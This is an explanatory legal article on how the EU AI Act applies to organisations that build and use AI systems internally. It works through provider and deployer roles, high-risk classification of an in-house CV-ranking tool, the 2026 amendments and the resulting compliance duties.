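# Does the EU AI Act apply to AI systems built and used in-house?

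## The claim, and how the AI Act assigns duties

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI, attaches heavy duties to others and leaves most alone. Several compliance guides warn against assuming that an AI system is exempt from the Act if the organisation that built it keeps it in-house instead of selling it.

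The AI Act generally applies to AI systems built and used in-house. The heaviest duties fall on the "provider" of a system, and an organisation can become a provider by using a system it built itself. If the system has a use that the Act classes as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants, the organisation can owe the full set of provider duties from 2 December 2027. The Act doesn't apply in some narrower cases, mainly scientific research and some general-purpose models that never leave the company that trained them.

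### Three forms of the claim

Suppose an employer in the EU has its own developers write a CV-ranking tool that only its own recruiters use. The employer might have any of three reasons for thinking that the Act does not apply to it.

The AI Act can apply to an organisation that puts an AI system into service for its own use, as well as to one that sells a system. Article 2, which sets the law's scope, contains no exception for in-house use as such. The exceptions in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, a copy of that article with the 2026 amendments, concern such things as military systems, scientific research, testing before launch and purely personal use. The plainest argument that in-house systems are exempt, "We do not sell it", mistakes the Act for a law about trade. The mistake is understandable because the Act borrows many of its mechanisms from EU product-safety law.

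Running an AI system on an organisation's own servers does not exempt it from the AI Act. According to AI-Radar, a website with a guide to running AI on one's own premises, the law applies based on the system's use and risk, wherever the computers are. The text of the Act supports this, since nothing in Article 2 depends on hosting. Moving the servers abroad does not avoid the Act either, because it also covers providers and deployers outside the Union if anyone uses the system's output inside it. AI-Radar does say that organisations with their own servers can prove compliance more easily, because they hold the logs, the data and the model.

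Someone who says "We only use AI, so we are at most a deployer" accepts that the Act applies but disputes which role they have. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system, and its duties are much lighter than a provider's. This version of the claim is the most likely to mislead a careful person, because it is true of anyone who buys a finished tool and uses it as sold, but it doesn't hold for an organisation that builds its own. GDPR Register's *Provider vs Deployer*, a compliance guide, uses almost the same example and classes a company that builds a recruitment tool for internal use as a provider. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a law blog article on the Commission's high-risk guidelines, also counts an organisation as a provider if it creates an agent (an AI program that carries out tasks with some independence) to sift CVs or manage performance.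 An organisation can create such an agent without training a model of its own. The article's other provider cases include putting one's own brand on another company's high-risk system and substantially modifying such a system, though it notes that substantial modification is generally not an option with off-the-shelf tools that have a specific function.

It is much harder to say who holds these views. AI-Radar calls the in-house version "a common misconception", and GDPR Register writes that many organisations assume they are only users of AI. Neither names such an organisation or offers a survey or other evidence. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, likewise reports a "common assumption" that anyone not building models from scratch is a deployer. The claim seems to appear in print only where somebody is rebutting it, with no named company, trade body or lawyer defending it.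 Nobody has shown that the claim is common, though it may be, since few organisations publish their reasons for thinking that a law does not bind them.

### Risk levels, systems and models

What the employer owes depends first on risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels.

The Act's strictest tier bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Systems built and used in-house are not exempt from these bans. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that the emotion-recognition ban covers use as well as sale, with an exception for medical and safety purposes. An employer that builds a tool to read its employees' moods therefore breaks the law by using it, whatever its role under the Act.

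A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, such as a medical device, or the safety component of a product, that falls under the EU safety laws in Annex I and needs an outside assessment under them. Or it may serve one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. A system in one of these areas qualifies under Annex III only if its intended purpose matches a listed use, so software that filters job applications is included, while a tool that formats the personnel department's newsletter is not. Data Protection Report notes that the Commission classifies a system the same way whether or not a human takes part in the decision.

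Below these are systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots, which must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine. Everything else counts as minimal risk, a group estimated to include 85% of AI systems when the Commission drafted the law. So an organisation with a typical in-house tool may be right that it has almost no duties under the Act, but the same would be true if it sold the tool. At every level of risk, providers and deployers have one light duty under Article 4, which is to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

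All of this concerns AI *systems*. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI *models*, such as the large language models behind chatbots. A model is a component that becomes part of a system when someone adds the rest, such as a user interface. If the employer licenses a language model from a developer and builds its CV tool on top, the developer remains the provider of the model, and the employer becomes the provider of the system. AI-Radar says that a company hosting an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) is "typically" a deployer. This holds for a company that runs somebody else's system unchanged, but a company that turns the model into a recruitment tool can't safely rely on it.

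### When the rules apply

The EU is phasing in the Act, and in 2026 it changed the timetable through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
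| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for the products in Annex I |

Guides written before the summer of 2026 give an outdated start date, 2 August 2026, for the Annex III rules. The rules were delayed mainly because technical standards were missing. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had by then published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management.

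The same timeline gives 29 May 2026 as the date the Parliament and the Council adopted the Omnibus, which looks like a mistake. A footnote in the official text dates the Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives 8 July as the date of signature. The regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

For in-house builders, the amended Article 111(2) may matter more than the delay. If an organisation puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant rules take effect, those rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. The employer's CV tool, in use since 2026 and unchanged, would therefore still be outside the high-risk rules in 2028. This exemption depends on the system's age, so a vendor's tool of the same age would be treated the same way. A team that keeps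 improving its software may not be able to rely on the exemption for long. The bans apply regardless of age, and systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The Omnibus did not change the definitions that determine whether the Act covers in-house systems. Its changes to Article 3 add terms for smaller companies and narrow the phrase "safety component", so that a component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. For example, a factory that builds its own tool to speed up a production line now has a stronger case than before that the tool is not high-risk, unless the tool's failure would endanger people or property.

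### Providers, deployers and the three triggers

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then, under its own name or trademark, places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition applies whether or not the provider charges for the system. An employer that commissions its CV tool from a contractor and launches it under its own name fits the definition as well as one whose own programmers wrote the tool.

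A deployer is anyone using an AI system under their authority, except private individuals using one in their personal lives. The definition does not require someone else to have built the system. One organisation can therefore be both provider and deployer of the same system, as the employer in the example is.

Three events bring a system under the Act:

- *Placing on the market* means making a system or a general-purpose model available in the Union for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or free.
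- *Putting into service* means supplying a system for its first use, either to a deployer or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose".
- *Use* is what a deployer does with the system from then on.

The CV tool is never placed on the market, but it is put into service, and its use begins, on the day the recruiters start working with it. The Commission interprets "putting into service" the same way in its guidelines on prohibited practices. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the guidelines, the term includes "in-house development and deployment".

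For general-purpose models, the definition of a provider includes only placing on the market. Putting into service applies only to systems, so it is harder to determine whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company that trained it than whether it covers the CV tool.

### Where the mistake comes from

A reader who relies on summaries can easily make this mistake in good faith, because even good summaries leave out the words "own use".

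For example, *AI Transparency* (2026), a briefing on chatbots and synthetic content by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, says that a provider develops an AI system and then "makes that system available to others" by selling it, licensing it or "putting it into use". The last phrase evidently means putting into service, but the sentence treats this as a way of supplying others. Under Article 3(11), an organisation can put a system into service without involving anyone else. Read literally, the summary excludes the employer with the CV tool, although the statute covers that employer. The sentence is only a passing reminder, though, and the firm does not argue that in-house systems are exempt.

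A Corporate Compliance Insights article makes a similar omission in its description of deployers. It describes them as organisations that "use AI systems developed by others", and says providers are responsible for meeting the requirements before a system enters the EU market. An organisation that uses a system it developed itself fits neither description. The article aims to warn that the line between the roles is blurry, and explains how a deployer can become a provider by modifying or rebranding a system, but it doesn't cover organisations that build a system from the start for internal use.

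GDPR Register gets the recruitment example right but refers at one point to "internal use at scale". The definition of "putting into service" sets no minimum scale, so it covers a tool for three recruiters as well as one for three hundred.

The European Commission's general questions and answers have also contributed to the confusion. They correctly state that the Act covers those who put a system into service or use it, but they illustrate the roles with two separate organisations, a developer of a CV-screening tool and a bank that uses it. That is the ordinary case, but it doesn't show what happens when the bank builds the tool itself. The same page describes the exemption for research and development as covering work "before an AI system or model is released on the market". On that wording, a system that never reaches the market would count as research for as long as it ran. The page omits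 that, under Article 2(8), the exemption also ends when someone puts the system into service.

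## Why a provider's own use counts as putting into service

The AI Act includes "own use" in its definition of putting into service, which departs from the usual rule in EU product law. The *Blue Guide* (2022), the Commission's handbook on that law, states that making a product for one's own use doesn't place it on the market unless the particular law covers own use.

The argument that an in-house builder is a provider combines three provisions. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that put AI systems into service in the Union, Article 3(3) defines a provider, and Article 3(11) defines putting into service. Together they set these conditions:

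1. The organisation develops the system, or has someone develop it.
2. It supplies the system for first use.
3. That use is the organisation's own.
4. The use is in the Union and for the system's intended purpose.
5. The system goes into service under the organisation's own name or trademark.

On an ordinary reading, the employer from the earlier example meets all five conditions when its recruiters start ranking applicants with the tool its developers wrote. *Internal deployment EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treats this reading as arguable, not settled. The second and fifth conditions are the easiest to dispute, and the fourth raises problems for pilot projects and for companies outside the EU.

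### Can an organisation supply itself?

"Supply" suggests two parties. According to the Blue Guide, making a product available on the market presupposes an offer or agreement between at least two persons to transfer ownership, possession or some other right. The AI Act uses "supply" in its definitions of both making available and putting into service, so a lawyer could argue that the word means the same in each. The employer's programmers and recruiters belong to one legal person, so on this argument no supply has taken place.

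Article 3(11) covers supply for first use "directly to the deployer or for own use in the Union". If supply always needed an outside recipient who then used the system, the words "own use" would be redundant, because that recipient would be a deployer and the first half of the phrase would already cover the case. Reading "own use" as the recipient's own use doesn't help, since the recipient would still be the deployer. The phrase was already in the Commission's original proposal of April 2021, so it wasn't a late addition.

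Older product laws work the same way. The Blue Guide lists the directives on machinery, measuring instruments, equipment for explosive atmospheres and civil explosives as examples of laws that cover own use. Under laws that cover putting into service, a product is put into service when the end user first uses it in the Union. If an employer provides the product for its employees, their first use counts. Whoever puts the product into service generally has the same responsibilities as a manufacturer that sells one, including the conformity assessment. Legislators can also exempt own use. For example, people who build a recreational boat for themselves are exempt from these duties if they don't put it on the market within five years. The AI Act has no equivalent exemption for organisations.

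One example in the guide goes further than its general rule by treating PCs that a computer manufacturer gives to its employees as placed on the market. The law firm Cooley noted in *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022) that this example has implications for the own-use exemption. The guide may treat the PCs this way because the company makes the same ones for sale. The example hardly matters for AI systems, because putting into service covers own use anyway. It could matter for general-purpose models, where only placing on the market counts, but a single hypothetical example is weak support for concluding that using a model in-house places it on the market.

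The Blue Guide is not law, and it predates the AI Act. Noerr's *Blue Guide*, a law firm's commentary, complains that even officials so often use the guide without question that its statement that it isn't binding can seem like a mere formality. The guide is still relevant here because the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act refer readers to it for the meaning of these terms.

### Unbranded tools, contractors and sister companies

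Many internal tools have no brand. The developers know the CV tool by the name of its code folder, for example, and the recruiters call it "the ranker". This raises the question of whether the employer puts it into service "under its own name or trademark".

No authority has directly answered whether an in-house tool meets the name requirement. When several companies are involved, the requirement identifies the one that presents the product as its own. That is why, under the Blue Guide, a company that sells somebody else's product under its own brand takes on the manufacturer's responsibilities. An in-house tool usually has only one candidate. Product law also requires manufacturers to put their name on the product, its packaging or its papers, so a missing name is normally a breach of that duty and not a way to avoid it. The better view is that an organisation uses its own name when it introduces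 a tool to its staff as the organisation's tool. If a court insisted on a visible label, any organisation could opt out by leaving off its logo. But the AI Act has its own definition, separate from product law's, and the official guidance gives less help on this condition than on any other.

Hiring a contractor changes little, because Article 3(3) includes an organisation that "has an AI system developed". The Blue Guide adds that a manufacturer who subcontracts must keep overall control of the product and obtain the information needed to meet its duties, and cannot pass on its responsibility. The contract therefore matters to the employer, because if the contractor keeps the training data and test results, the employer may have to produce documentation that it has no means of writing. The answer could differ if the contractor delivers the tool under its own name, because the contractor then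 looks like a provider and the employer like a deployer.

The provider is harder to identify in a corporate group. Suppose a group's IT company builds the tool and a sister company uses it to recruit. The two companies are separate legal persons, so one clearly supplies the tool to the other. In a comparable example in the Blue Guide, a toy manufacturer places toys on the market by sending them to its own distribution branch. If the IT company presents the tool as its own, it is the provider and the sister company is the deployer. If the sister company ordered the tool and launches it under its own name, the sister company is both provider and deployer. It is unclear from the definition which company is the provider if the tool carries only a trademark that the whole group shares.

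Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a deployer has "authority" over a system if it takes responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is used, even if it lacks technical control. The Commission says expressly that this holds in group structures. Individual employees who follow the company's instructions are not separate deployers. Moving the developers into a subsidiary therefore affects which company owes the provider's duties, but it doesn't remove those duties.

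### When a pilot becomes first use

The employer might give the tool to three recruiters for a month's trial. If they run it on last year's applications, for vacancies that are already filled, the employer is probably still testing, and the Act does not apply to testing before a system is put into service (Article 2(8)). If they use the rankings to decide whom to interview, this is very likely first use, because the tool is doing the job the employer built it for and the results affect real applicants.

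The Act allows some live trials. Under Article 3(57), as set out on the European Commission's definitions page, "testing in real-world conditions" does not count as putting into service if it meets all the conditions in Article 57 or Article 60. Article 57 covers regulatory sandboxes, which are test schemes supervised by an authority, and Article 60 covers tests outside them. The testing must be temporary, and it must aim to gather reliable data and check that the system conforms to the Act. The definition doesn't specify how to treat a live trial that fails these conditions, but it presumably counts as putting into service, since the conditions would otherwise have little point.

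Calling a system's use a "pilot" does not by itself stop it from counting as putting into service. An informal trial with real applicants and no end date is the employer's first use of the system. Counting the pilot as first use can occasionally help the employer, because the exemption for older systems depends on when a system went into service. But an employer that relies on a 2027 pilot to qualify for that exemption can't sensibly also argue that the pilot was only a test.

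A related problem is that Article 3(12) defines "intended purpose" by reference to the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and a small internal tool may have none of these. It would be odd if the tool then had no intended purpose. For products in general, the Blue Guide's fallback is the ordinary use that follows from the product's design and construction. On that test, software that takes in CVs and returns a ranked list has a fairly plain purpose. In-house, the same organisation intends the use and carries it out, so its actual practice is good evidence of what it intended.

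### The Commission's guidance on in-house systems

The Commission has addressed own use in two sets of guidelines. Under the earlier set, published in February 2025 on prohibited practices, putting into service includes in-house work, but commentators quote the key phrase differently. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by a privacy think tank, quotes it as "in-house development or deployment". The law firm Freshfields has "and" instead of "or", as does *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

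The word "and" matters because the Future of Privacy Forum has a serious objection to the passage. It calls the inclusion of in-house development a significant extension of the Act's definition, and points out that Article 2(8) excludes development before a system goes into service. The same activity would then be both inside and outside the law. If the Commission meant that development alone is enough, the objection is right, since Article 3(11) requires a supply for first use. With "and", the phrase describes an organisation that builds a system and then uses it, which creates no conflict because the exemption covers the building and ends when the use begins. On either reading, the objection helps an organisation whose system is unfinished, but not an employer whose recruiters already rely on theirs.

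In February 2025 the European Commission (2025) approved only the content of a draft of these guidelines, and stated that they would apply from their formal adoption, once all the language versions were ready. The Commission's later guidelines cite the final version as dated 29 July 2025. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the guidelines have been available in all official EU languages since that day.

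The second set concerns Article 50, which requires organisations to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to mark certain AI-generated content. Here the European Commission is more direct, giving as one example of a provider a company or public authority that builds its own chatbot and, under its name or trademark, puts it into service "for its own use". It also describes a company that builds a generative system in-house and uses it to make deepfakes. That company is both a provider, which must mark the output in a machine-readable form, and a deployer, which must label the deepfakes so that people can see what they are.

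Article 50 can require very little of a provider. Providers must tell people that they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. One of the Commission's examples of an obvious case, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, is an internal AI assistant for properly trained staff. An employer with such an assistant is a provider but need not add a notice.

The formal status of the Article 50 guidelines is a little unclear. The Commission approved the content of a draft on 20 July 2026, as the title of its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) indicates. Its web page for the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November 2026, describes the guidelines as adopted and offers most of the language versions, but gives no date for formal adoption. If the Commission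 followed the same steps as in 2025, it probably adopted the guidelines along with the translations.

Neither set of guidelines is binding, and the European Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. There is also little enforcement practice to draw on. When the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the prohibitions about a year after they took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action under them. The case for treating in-house builders as providers therefore rests mainly on the wording of Article 3(11). The guidelines support this reading, and the chatbot example fits the wording naturally.

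### Building, configuring and buying

An employer that buys its software can also become a provider, because Article 25(1) transfers the provider's role to someone who makes certain changes to a system that another company supplied.

| What the employer does | Its role | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses a finished CV tool and uses it as sold | Deployer | Article 3(4) |
| Builds a CV tool, or orders one, and launches it under its own name | Provider and deployer | Article 3(3) and (4) |
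| Puts its own name on a bought high-risk tool | Provider and deployer, unless a contract allocates the provider's duties otherwise | Article 25(1)(a) |
| Substantially modifies a bought high-risk tool | Provider and deployer | Article 25(1)(b) |
| Changes the purpose of a bought system so that it becomes high-risk | Provider and deployer | Article 25(1)(c) |

Under Article 3(23), a change is a "substantial modification" only if the original provider did not foresee or plan it in its conformity assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. An employer that sets the minimum years of experience in a menu the vendor supplied for this is only using the product. Retraining the vendor's ranking model on the employer's own past hiring decisions can be a substantial modification, unless the vendor planned for it. In a similar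 European Commission example for generative systems, a company that modifies an existing system with new training data and puts the result into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new system, while the original provider remains responsible for the old one.

An agent that sifts CVs is often partly built and partly bought. Data Protection Report counts an organisation that creates such an agent as a provider. The employer has developed an AI system in the ordinary sense if it takes a licensed model, connects it to the applicant database, writes the ranking instructions and gives recruiters a page to use it from. The definition of a "downstream provider" in Article 3(68) supports this, since it includes anyone who provides a system that integrates an AI model, whether the model is their own or another company's.

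Suppose instead that a recruiter opens a general-purpose assistant, pastes in ten CVs and asks for a ranking. It would be a stretch to say that the employer has developed anything. Article 25(1)(c) might still apply, on the theory that the employer has changed the assistant's purpose to a high-risk one. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, lists as an open question whether simply using a system for a new high-risk purpose is enough to modify its purpose. Many cases fall between the single prompt and the full agent, such as a saved set of instructions that the whole department shares, and nobody has settled at what point the employer becomes a provider. An employer whose recruiters use the same saved instructions for every vacancy would be unwise to assume that it is only a deployer.

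Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25, which should settle some of this. In September 2026 Slaughter and May still found "little guidance to help" and couldn't say how much assistance the original provider owes the new one. The firm also sees a degree of legal fiction in the arrangement, because many provider duties depend on knowledge or control that a customer may not have. That criticism is fair where a customer has altered a vendor's product without access to its training data or design records, but much weaker where an organisation wrote the system itself.

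### Organisations outside the Union

A provider's place of establishment makes no difference if it puts a system into service in the Union. If a company in Chicago builds a CV tool and its recruiters in Dublin start using it, that is the company's own use in the Union, and the analysis is the same as for an Irish employer.

Now suppose the recruiters are in Chicago as well. They rank applicants for jobs in Dublin and send the shortlist to the Irish office. Because the Irish office uses the shortlist, the Act applies to the company at least as a deployer under the rule on output in Article 2(1)(c), which Freshfields also summarises.

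It is less certain whether the company is also a provider. Article 3(11) refers to own use "in the Union", and this company uses its tool in Illinois. On a strict reading, the company has not put the tool into service, so it is not a provider and owes only the lighter duties. The European Commission seems to take a broader view. Its transparency guidelines refer to third-country "providers" of systems that nobody has placed on the market or put into service in the Union, which makes sense only if a company can be a provider without doing either there. The broader view also fits the purpose of the rule. According to Slaughter and May, the recitals show that the legislators wanted, at least in part, to stop organisations from sending data out of the EU for processing and taking the results back in. A company that keeps its tool in Chicago to serve its Dublin office comes close to doing that.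 Even so, the wording of the definition supports the strict reading, and a court could adopt it.

This reach has limits. The European Commission says that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" should not by itself bring a non-EU provider of an interactive or generative system into scope. Deployers outside the Union have Article 50 duties if they themselves foresee that the output will be used in the Union. Slaughter and May objects that it's unclear what a provider must do to benefit from the first limit, especially as the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems suggest that restrictions in the terms of use may not be enough.

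That uncertainty mostly affects companies that release output to the public and lose track of it, because an in-house user normally knows where its output goes. If the Chicago company hires only in the United States and a manager opens a shortlist while on holiday in Spain, the use is incidental. If the company sends shortlists to Dublin every week, it can hardly call their use there unforeseeable.

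A non-EU company that counts as a provider may also have to appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the Union that carries out some of the provider's obligations on its behalf. Slaughter and May warns that the role involves more than receiving correspondence. A group's Irish subsidiary is an obvious candidate, but it would need access to the parent's compliance records to do the job.

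## What an organisation owes when its in-house system is high-risk

The employer becomes both provider and deployer of the CV-ranking tool once its recruiters start using it, because the Act counts a builder's use of its own system as putting that system into service. The employer's obligations in each role depend on whether the tool is high-risk.

### Why the CV tool is high-risk

Point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The wording alone covers a tool that ranks applicants.

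The most detailed official reading is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May 2026. One of its examples, which closely resembles the employer's tool, is software that compares CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data and gives recruiters scores or a "top 5" list. The Commission classes this software as high-risk. The example covers a company's own recruiters as well as outside ones, so the classification doesn't depend on whether anyone sold the software.

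The draft is not binding. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a compliance-software vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The final version does not seem to have appeared by early December. Details may change, but the ranking example follows Annex III so closely that the Commission is unlikely to reverse it.

The European Commission's position is that a recruitment tool can be high-risk even if a recruiter reads every shortlist and makes the decision, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human review doesn't change. Article 14 also requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so if oversight took a system out of the category, complying with Article 14 would exempt a provider from the high-risk rules. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on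 high-risk AI*, also warns employers that a tool that materially influences an employment decision may be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

Human involvement can still matter under Article 6(3), which exempts some Annex III systems that don't materially influence decisions. A system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
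- It improves the result of human work that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing files.

The CV tool meets none of them. The European Commission considers scoring or ranking data to be more than a narrow procedural task, and recommending or evaluating a particular case to be more than preparation. The tool also runs before the recruiters have assessed anyone, so there is no completed human work for it to improve or check.

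Even a tool that met one of the conditions would lose the exemption if it profiled people. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law: automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work. Predicting from a CV how well a person would do a job is clearly profiling. Simply grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it may involve no prediction or judgement about them.

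Some recruitment software qualifies for the exemption. The European Commission's examples include a tool that checks applicants' bar membership numbers against official registers, one that schedules interviews and one that organises CVs in a searchable database. Under the draft guidelines, an employer could not obtain the exemption by splitting its tool into a harmless CV reader and a separate ranking module, because components count as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. The same rule applies to AI agents that work together.

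An employer that relies on the exemption must still document its assessment before first use and register the tool in the EU database. The 2026 amendments simplified registration but kept both duties. Authorities can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules.

### The requirements for the tool itself

The employer must meet the requirements before the recruiters first use the tool on a real vacancy. Article 8 requires the tool to comply with Articles 9 to 15, taking account of its intended purpose and the state of the art.

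| Requirement | What the employer does |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identifies how the tool could harm applicants, for example by marking down career breaks, then reduces those risks and repeats the exercise throughout the tool's life |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Checks that the training and test data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and examines them for bias |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Records how the developers built and tested the tool, in enough detail for an authority to judge compliance |
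| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Makes the software log events automatically |
| Instructions (Article 13) | Tells the recruiters what the tool is for, how accurate it is and where it fails |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Designs the tool so that recruiters can understand, ignore or override a ranking |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Measures accuracy and protects against errors and attacks, such as hidden text in a CV that manipulates the ranking |

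Data governance is likely to be the hardest obligation to meet. A company that trains a ranking model on its own past hiring decisions also trains it on whatever prejudice went into them. Testing for this may require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity or health, which employers often don't hold and which the GDPR restricts. Article 4a of the AI Act, added in 2026, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary. The employer must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, delete the data afterwards and keep the data from other parties, which could complicate hiring an outside firm to run the test.

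Written instructions are useful even when the users are colleagues, because the developers know things about the tool that the recruiters don't. The instructions also help to fix the tool's intended purpose. If they limit the tool to first-round screening for office jobs, a manager who uses it to choose people for redundancy is clearly outside that purpose.

Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps" can use a simplified form for the technical documentation. The 2026 amendments also extended a simplified way of setting up quality management from microenterprises to all SMEs. A large company with a three-person data team gets neither concession, because the thresholds depend on the size of the company.

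### From quality management to incident reports

Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for design, testing, data handling, monitoring and incident reporting. The system must also set out the responsibilities of management and staff. A software vendor may already have most of this, but an employer that has never sold software probably has to create it for the CV tool. Article 17 lets the employer scale the quality management system to its size.

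The employer then carries out the conformity assessment itself. For recruitment systems, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", which involves no outside assessor. The employer verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, checks the technical documentation against the requirements in the table, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the tool. A market surveillance authority can ask for the evidence later, and a rejected applicant's complaint could easily prompt it to do so. The employer therefore takes a risk if it treats the assessment as a formality, which may be tempting when no customer is asking questions.

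The employer then takes three formal steps, which the European Commission lists in its answers to common questions. First, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the tool meets the requirements and that the employer takes responsibility for it. Second, it affixes the CE marking, the mark used on toys and electrical goods. An internal web tool has no packaging, so the mark can go on the recruiters' login screen, along with the provider's contact details. Third, it registers itself and the tool in the EU database before first use. The entry is public for employment systems, so applicants, journalists and competitors can find out that the company ranks candidates with AI. This may be the Act's most noticeable consequence for an in-house tool, since outsiders might otherwise never learn about it.

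The employer must keep the documentation for ten years after putting the tool into service, and the logs for at least six months. If the employer finds that the tool doesn't comply, it must correct, disable or withdraw the tool.

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after launch. The employer already has the rankings, the interview results and the names of the people it hired, whereas a vendor would have to collect performance data from its customers. The employer could use these records to check every quarter, for example, whether the tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

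The employer must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, generally within 15 days. These include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discrimination by the CV tool against older applicants could count. Article 73(1) places the duty on providers of systems "placed on the Union market", but the employer would gain little by arguing that it never placed the tool on the market. Article 73(9) also refers to systems put into service, and Article 26(5) separately requires a deployer to inform the authorities of a serious incident.

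### Duties as deployer

Article 26 adds a second set of duties, which apply to the employer as deployer. It must follow the provider's instructions, so here the recruiters must follow the instructions the developers wrote. It must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, so a junior recruiter who would need permission to depart from the ranking is a poor choice. It must also ensure that the input data under its control suit the tool's purpose, monitor how the tool works and keep the logs. Much of this overlaps with what the employer already does as provider, and one set of procedures can cover both roles.

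The duties to inform people are new. The employer must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk AI system to help make decisions about them. If existing staff can apply for vacancies through the tool, the employer must also inform them and their representatives before using it. If a decision significantly affects an applicant, they can ask under Article 86 for a clear explanation of the tool's role and the main reasons for the decision, and their rank alone would not be enough.

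Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before first use. It covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. An ordinary private employer is exempt for its CV tool, but a city council that built the same tool would have to do the assessment. Since the 2026 amendments, the council can refer to its data protection impact assessment instead of repeating the relevant parts.

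### The help-desk chatbot

If the same employer builds a chatbot that tells staff how to reset a password or claim travel expenses, the chatbot isn't high-risk, because Annex III lists no such use. The employer then has only the light duties on AI literacy and transparency, not the duties described above.

The chatbot can become high-risk as it gains functions. According to the European Commission, an assistant that answers new employees' questions falls outside the recruitment category, but it may fall under point 4(b), on managing workers, if it affects their terms of work, monitors them or feeds into performance evaluations. A help-desk chatbot that reports to managers which employees ask the most basic questions would risk falling under that point.

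Describing a system too broadly can also make it high-risk. In the general part of the draft, the European Commission says that if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will include those uses. An employer that launches an internal assistant with the message "use it for all your work" might therefore become the provider of a high-risk system even if no recruiter has used it. This reading stretches the statute, which defines intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies. But the problem is easier to avoid in-house than on the open market. The employer can exclude recruitment and staff appraisal in its usage policy, give no examples that contradict the policy, and enforce it, because the users are its own employees.

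### The hospital's diagnostic tool

A hospital builds software that looks for signs of lung cancer in scans, and only its own radiologists use it. If a company sold this software, it would be a medical device that normally needs assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products. The software would then be high-risk under Article 6(1), and the duties for high-risk systems would start on 2 August 2028.

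The AI Act has no in-house exemption like the one in Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation, which lifts most of that regulation's requirements for devices that a health institution makes and uses itself. The device must still meet the general safety and performance requirements, and the institution must work under a suitable quality management system, publish a declaration about the device and review experience from its clinical use. It must also justify its conclusion that no equivalent device on the market would meet its patients' needs at an appropriate level of performance. It may not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.

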